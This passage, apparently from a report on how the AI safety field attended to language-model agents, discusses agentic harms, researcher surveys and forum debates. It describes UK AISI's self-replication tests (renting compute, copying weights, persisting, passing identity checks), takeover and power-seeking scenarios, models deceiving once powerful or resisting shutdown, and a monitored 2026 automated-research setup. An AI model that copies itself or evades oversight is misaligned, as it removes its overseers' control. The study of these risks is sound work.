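| Directness of impact | Its actions affect the world without a person in between | Little: a person decided what to do | Yes: the program sent the email |
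| Goal-directedness | It behaves as if it had been designed for a particular objective | Partly: feedback rewarded answers that people liked | Yes: it worked towards the email to Dana |
| Long-term planning | Its decisions depend on one another over time | Little | Little: three steps |

The table shows why the agent loop mattered to people who did not expect a takeover. Adding the loop to a model changes the directness of impact most, and it can do so even if the model itself does not improve.

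Chan and his colleagues expected several kinds of harm as systems became more agentic. Some harms would be slow and spread across society, which would make them hard to trace to any one decision. People might also collectively lose power, for instance by handing over decisions until nobody could easily take them back. This loss resembles the conclusion of Carlsmith's argument, but it does not require a power-seeking machine.

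*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* also addressed a worry common among researchers who studied bias and other existing harms, that talk of AI "agents" would let companies blame the machine. The paper argued that recognising agency in a system does not reduce the responsibility of the people who build and use it, and it pointed to the economic and military incentives behind their decisions. For example, a bank that lets an agent approve loans is still responsible for that choice, however the agent reaches its answers.

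### Component skills for self-replication

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took up ARC's question by building RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. AISI divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters from where its developer keeps them, installing the model on new computers, and remaining on them for a long time.

UK AISI tested these skills separately, not as a complete escape. A model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, at least by the route the institute had in mind, but one that can do them all may still be unable to combine them.

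In the first results, from 2025, five leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the tasks it involves. They could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves, but had difficulty passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

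That measure is easy to satisfy. A success rate of only 7% per attempt is enough, because it gives about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰). At that rate, an agent that had to complete four tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 40,000 runs. The measure suits tasks such as debugging a program, where an agent can keep trying without consequence, but it is misleading where a single failure, such as a rejected identity document, alerts somebody.

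Later models did much better. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that success on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, according to a December 2025 review of two years of testing. General skill had also grown. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

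These figures support Carlsmith's first premise, that systems with the relevant abilities would become possible. They are not evidence for or against his premises about misaligned goals, because the testers told the models what to do.

UK AISI also warned that the skills were improving only in "controlled, simplified environments". Where it could, it simulated payment companies and cloud providers so that a successful model would not take anyone's money or computers. Real providers employ people who look for suspicious customers and close their accounts, and a model that has copied itself in the simulation has not had to get past them.

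## How much attention the field gave to language-model agents

In 2021, Kenton and colleagues complained that researchers paid little attention to systems that act through text. It is hard to tell whether the field neglected language-model agents, because nobody measured this at the time. The evidence comes from surveys, comment threads and an analysis of the field's writings, all produced for other purposes.

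### What three surveys asked

Between 2020 and 2022, three teams surveyed different groups of researchers. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked people who worked on AI safety and governance how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, about controversies in their field. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) asked machine-learning researchers for forecasts.

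| Survey | People surveyed | Date | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Prominent AI safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | 75 of 135 (56%) |
| Michael and colleagues | Authors of at least two papers at the main NLP venues in three years | May to June 2022 | 327, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified |
| AI Impacts | Authors at two large machine-learning conferences in 2021 | June to August 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%), some of them partial |

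None of the three published a question about the risks of language models that act with tools.

Clarke and colleagues ran their survey in the month that Gao published his design for a language-model agent. They told respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause:

- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
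- training accidentally teaches several AI systems to seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future;
- developments in AI make a war between humans much worse;
- somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median answers for the five scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians, and each scenario got an answer of 70% or more from at least one person. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

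The scenarios describe what goes wrong without specifying how engineers built the system. A language-model agent could be the hostile system in the first scenario or the tool somebody misuses in the last, so a respondent who worried about such agents could express that worry under several scenarios. Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments, and Clarke and colleagues reported that most of these had never been written up publicly. The team did not publish the descriptions, so outsiders cannot check whether any involved a language model. In a reply to readers of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on LessWrong, the team acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped and advised treating the results only as "signposts".

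Michael and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with 32 statements. The statement closest to safety researchers' concerns was that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Among those who took a side, 36% agreed. Some respondents said they would have agreed with a milder version. Others objected to the word "decisions" because they thought every AI decision could be traced to a human decision about training data, design or use. That objection would apply equally to a question about language-model agents.

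Only one statement mentioned a model connected to equipment that acts. In response to it, 67% of respondents agreed that a model trained with access to data such as images and "sensor and actuator data" could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 51% for a model trained only on text. The statement did not address what such a model might do.

AI Impacts asked when various tasks would become feasible, and two of these resemble the work of a language-model agent. One was answering easily searchable questions better than an expert, after finding the answers on the internet. WebGPT had been doing a simpler version of this since December 2021. The other was providing telephone banking as well as human staff, including helping a customer order a replacement card. Respondents estimated how many years away these tasks were, or the chance that they would be feasible by a given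 date, and these questions did not cover what might go wrong.

The survey also included the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of an argument about AI risk. One premise is that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with its task. Of those who answered, 58% considered the problem very important or among the most important in the field. But 40% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 27% thought it more valuable. Many machine-learning researchers therefore considered power-seeking agents a serious problem, but one that could be worked on later.

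### Who chose the questions

A missing question is evidence about the people who wrote the survey, and the three teams chose their questions in different ways.

- Clarke and colleagues picked the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions. In 2020 these evidently did not include a scenario specifically about language models.
- Michael and colleagues looked for issues that NLP researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about, then voted on a long list of candidates. In early 2022, tool use was apparently not one of the field's best-known controversies.
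- AI Impacts repeated almost all of its questions from a survey in 2016, so that it could compare the answers. Its questionnaire says very little about what seemed important in 2022.

The third case is a good reason not to count all three surveys as separate evidence of neglect, because a survey that keeps the same questions for six years will miss any new subject, however much people discuss it.

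Small changes in wording can also affect survey answers. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people could not control future AI systems. The median answer was 10%, though it should have been lower than the first because loss of control is only one way this could happen. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that a more specific story might have seemed more believable. A question about language-model agents could have had the same problem.

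The results also depend on who answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* mentions an older survey in which people in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. It adds that people who consider the subject silly may not return a survey about it. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 58% of respondents were from the United States, compared with 35% of members of the main professional association. Twitter was the most common way respondents had heard about the survey.

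Respondents to that survey guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% agreed. People active in the field had greatly overestimated the popularity of a view they kept hearing about, so public debates can be a misleading guide to what researchers in a field believe.

### How a computer sorted the field's writings

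*Researching Alignment Research*, by Kirchner and colleagues, divided alignment research into five groups that separated language models from agents. The researchers studied what people had written instead of asking for their opinions. Their analysis was "unsupervised", meaning that a computer grouped similar texts without a list of topics. The researchers then labeled each group.

This kind of sorting can find large groups of similar texts, but it is poor at finding a small topic that shares its vocabulary with two large ones. The WebGPT paper, for example, discusses language models, human feedback and truthful answers, but also actions, an environment and reinforcement learning. A program that sorts by similarity could reasonably group it with texts on language models or with texts on reinforcement learning. If ten papers about language-model agents were spread across two groups of hundreds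 of texts each, the topic would not appear in either group's label.

A more serious limitation is that Kirchner and colleagues used texts collected only up to 21 March 2022, before most of the debate over language-model agents took place. Their collection therefore excludes SayCan, Veedrac's story about the paperclip script, Cotra's report on Alex, Lanham's proposal to inspect written reasoning and the main argument about WebGPT, all of which appeared later that year. The totals are also inconsistent. The five groups add up to 3,201 texts, but the two sources of those texts add up to 2,845, and the difference is unexplained.

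*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the forum version of the study, reports that the group on theoretical foundations contained most of the field's seminal work but was largely disconnected from the groups on agents and tools. This finding bears most directly on neglect, because language-model agents were a subject for both the theorists, who wrote a lot about agents in general, and the people studying the language models that companies had built. The two seem to have had little contact. Most of the theoretical work appeared on the Alignment Forum.

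*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a critic of the field, made a similar complaint in much stronger terms. It said that many alignment researchers were doing theory ["pretty disconnected from actual ML models"]. The post called for more people to work on the problem and offers an impression, so it adds little to the evidence from the sorting.

The forum user Larks published yearly reviews of the alignment literature, mainly to help donors. These reviews are not independent of Kirchner and colleagues' collection, which drew on the 2021 review. A list of research groups, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, is more independent but rough. Its entries include about ten people who measured whether models are truthful, an academic laboratory that worked on aligning language models, and four to six people who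 studied how reinforcement learning gives a system its values. These entries fit the same division between language models and systems trained to act. The list covers main projects, so it would miss someone who thought about agent loops for a week and then wrote a post.

### Comparing forum threads

Gao's 2020 design drew hardly any discussion on LessWrong. Two years later, Hilton's post trying to correct misconceptions about OpenAI drew a very long thread, which included the argument about giving WebGPT access to the web. This difference may exaggerate how much interest in language-model agents had grown, because the post was about OpenAI and the WebGPT argument was only part of the thread.

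Most of the later thread was about other things, such as whether OpenAI's leaders took existential risk seriously, why staff had left to found Anthropic, and whether the company had brought advanced AI closer. One commenter rewrote Hilton's post as if a cigarette company had published it. People had strong opinions about OpenAI whether or not they cared about browsers, while Gao was proposing a design nobody had built. Some readers may also have responded to Gao on his blog or in private.

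Comments are a better measure of controversy than of attention. Two people who disagree can write dozens of replies, while a reader who is convinced by a design and has nothing to add doesn't comment.

### Why people may have stayed silent

A lack of public statements about language-model agents is strong evidence of neglect only if researchers who discussed them would probably have published something. Suppose a historian starts by assuming a 50% chance that a laboratory's safety team never discussed such agents, then finds no public statement from the team. If a team that discussed them would have published something 90% of the time, the probability that this team never discussed them rises to about 91% (1/1.1). If it would have published only 20% of the time, the probability rises to about 56% (1/1.8). These numbers are invented, but some teams had good reasons not to publish, which puts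 them closer to the second case.

#### Keeping ideas private

Some researchers did not want to publish ideas that might speed up AI. In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture adopted a policy on "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread. MIRI had already tried working privately on its visible thoughts project. A working agent design is an obvious candidate for such secrecy, because other people could use it to make existing models more useful.

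Readers of Hilton's post also criticised OpenAI for publishing too much. One argued that a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project for fear of a German atomic bomb would not have sent centrifuge designs to Germany. Another said that people connected with OpenAI had agreed not to disparage it, and concluded that the absence of public criticism therefore meant less.

These cases show that some people held back ideas, but not that those ideas were about language-model agents. Conjecture's policy also came too late to explain any silence in 2020 or 2021. Gao, Kokotajlo and Veedrac all published their ideas in detail.

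#### Expecting danger from other systems

Many researchers expected the serious danger to come from systems much more capable than GPT-3. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) observed that many scenarios involving misaligned AI assumed at least human-level general intelligence. It argued that discussions of existential risk should also include less powerful systems, including existing ones.

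There was a theoretical reason for looking past current systems. In the thread about OpenAI, one commenter argued that the hardest alignment problems are those that appear only after everything has looked fine, such as a model that deceives people only once it is powerful. If so, experiments on weak models would reveal little about the problems that matter most. Another participant expected to see some evidence of power-seeking before it was too late, but said alignment researchers were divided on this. A researcher who accepted the first view could know a lot about language-model agents and still choose to study something else.

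#### Thinking the models were too weak

The explanation with the most direct support is that researchers paid little attention to language-model agents because they saw little immediate risk. Gao, OpenAI's WebGPT team and even Habryka, who objected to the WebGPT project, had all considered such agents and said the immediate risk from GPT-3 was small. Their statements don't show why other people never mentioned the subject, though it would be surprising if nobody else had reached the same conclusion.

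#### Having too few people

The field was very small. According to Hilton, OpenAI's main alignment group outside interpretability had seven members at the end of 2020. A commenter replied that this was accurate but misleading, because many people who cared about safety worked there in other roles. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* said that hardly anyone was working on the central difficulties of supervising systems more capable than people. With so few researchers, most topics would get little attention, so even a handful of texts about language-model agents could be a substantial share of the field's effort.

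### The case that agents were always central

Safety researchers did pay attention to agents in general. Clarke and colleagues wrote that most discussion of existential risk from AI concerned powerful, misaligned systems that take control of the future. The median respondent to their survey gave the three scenarios of this kind a combined probability of 50%. *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* reports that most approaches assumed a system that maximises expected utility, the usual theoretical description of an agent. Karnofsky had objected to the same assumption in 2012.

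On this view, researchers did not need a separate literature on language-model agents because the general theory, like Carlsmith's definition, already covered them. Theorists had also anticipated some of the later worries, such as systems that resist being switched off.

A theory that covers a system in principle may leave out what people need to know in practice. A theory of utility maximisers does not predict that an agent will keep repeating a failed search, that a web page can add instructions to its prompt, that editing a sentence may change its goal, or that a hobbyist will be able to run it at home. Researchers had to study language models and agent loops together to learn these things, and only a few did so in public before 2023.

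In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, 69% of respondents said that since first becoming involved in AI safety or governance, they had lowered their probability of a single system quickly dominating the world. This suggests that by 2020 many researchers were open to other accounts of how things might go wrong. It doesn't necessarily mean they had lost interest in agents, since they may have come to think that other disasters would happen first.

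### After language-model agents became common

Earlier systems had made it seem natural to separate language models from agents, and the division persisted after language-model agents appeared. In February 2024, ten months after AutoGPT became popular, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* still listed large language models separately from agents. Its examples overlap somewhat, since it lists adversarial training, in which researchers train a system on inputs designed to make it fail, under both agents and tools.

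By 2026 language-model agents were doing alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which four agents first survey earlier methods. Five others, which run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then spend up to 48 hours trying to correct the same fault in another model. Each of the five searches the web, proposes a method and writes a short paper about it. A monitor must approve an agent's code before the agent can train the other model, and a separate evaluator prevents the agents from accessing the test data. The agents share their results through a forum and a leaderboard.
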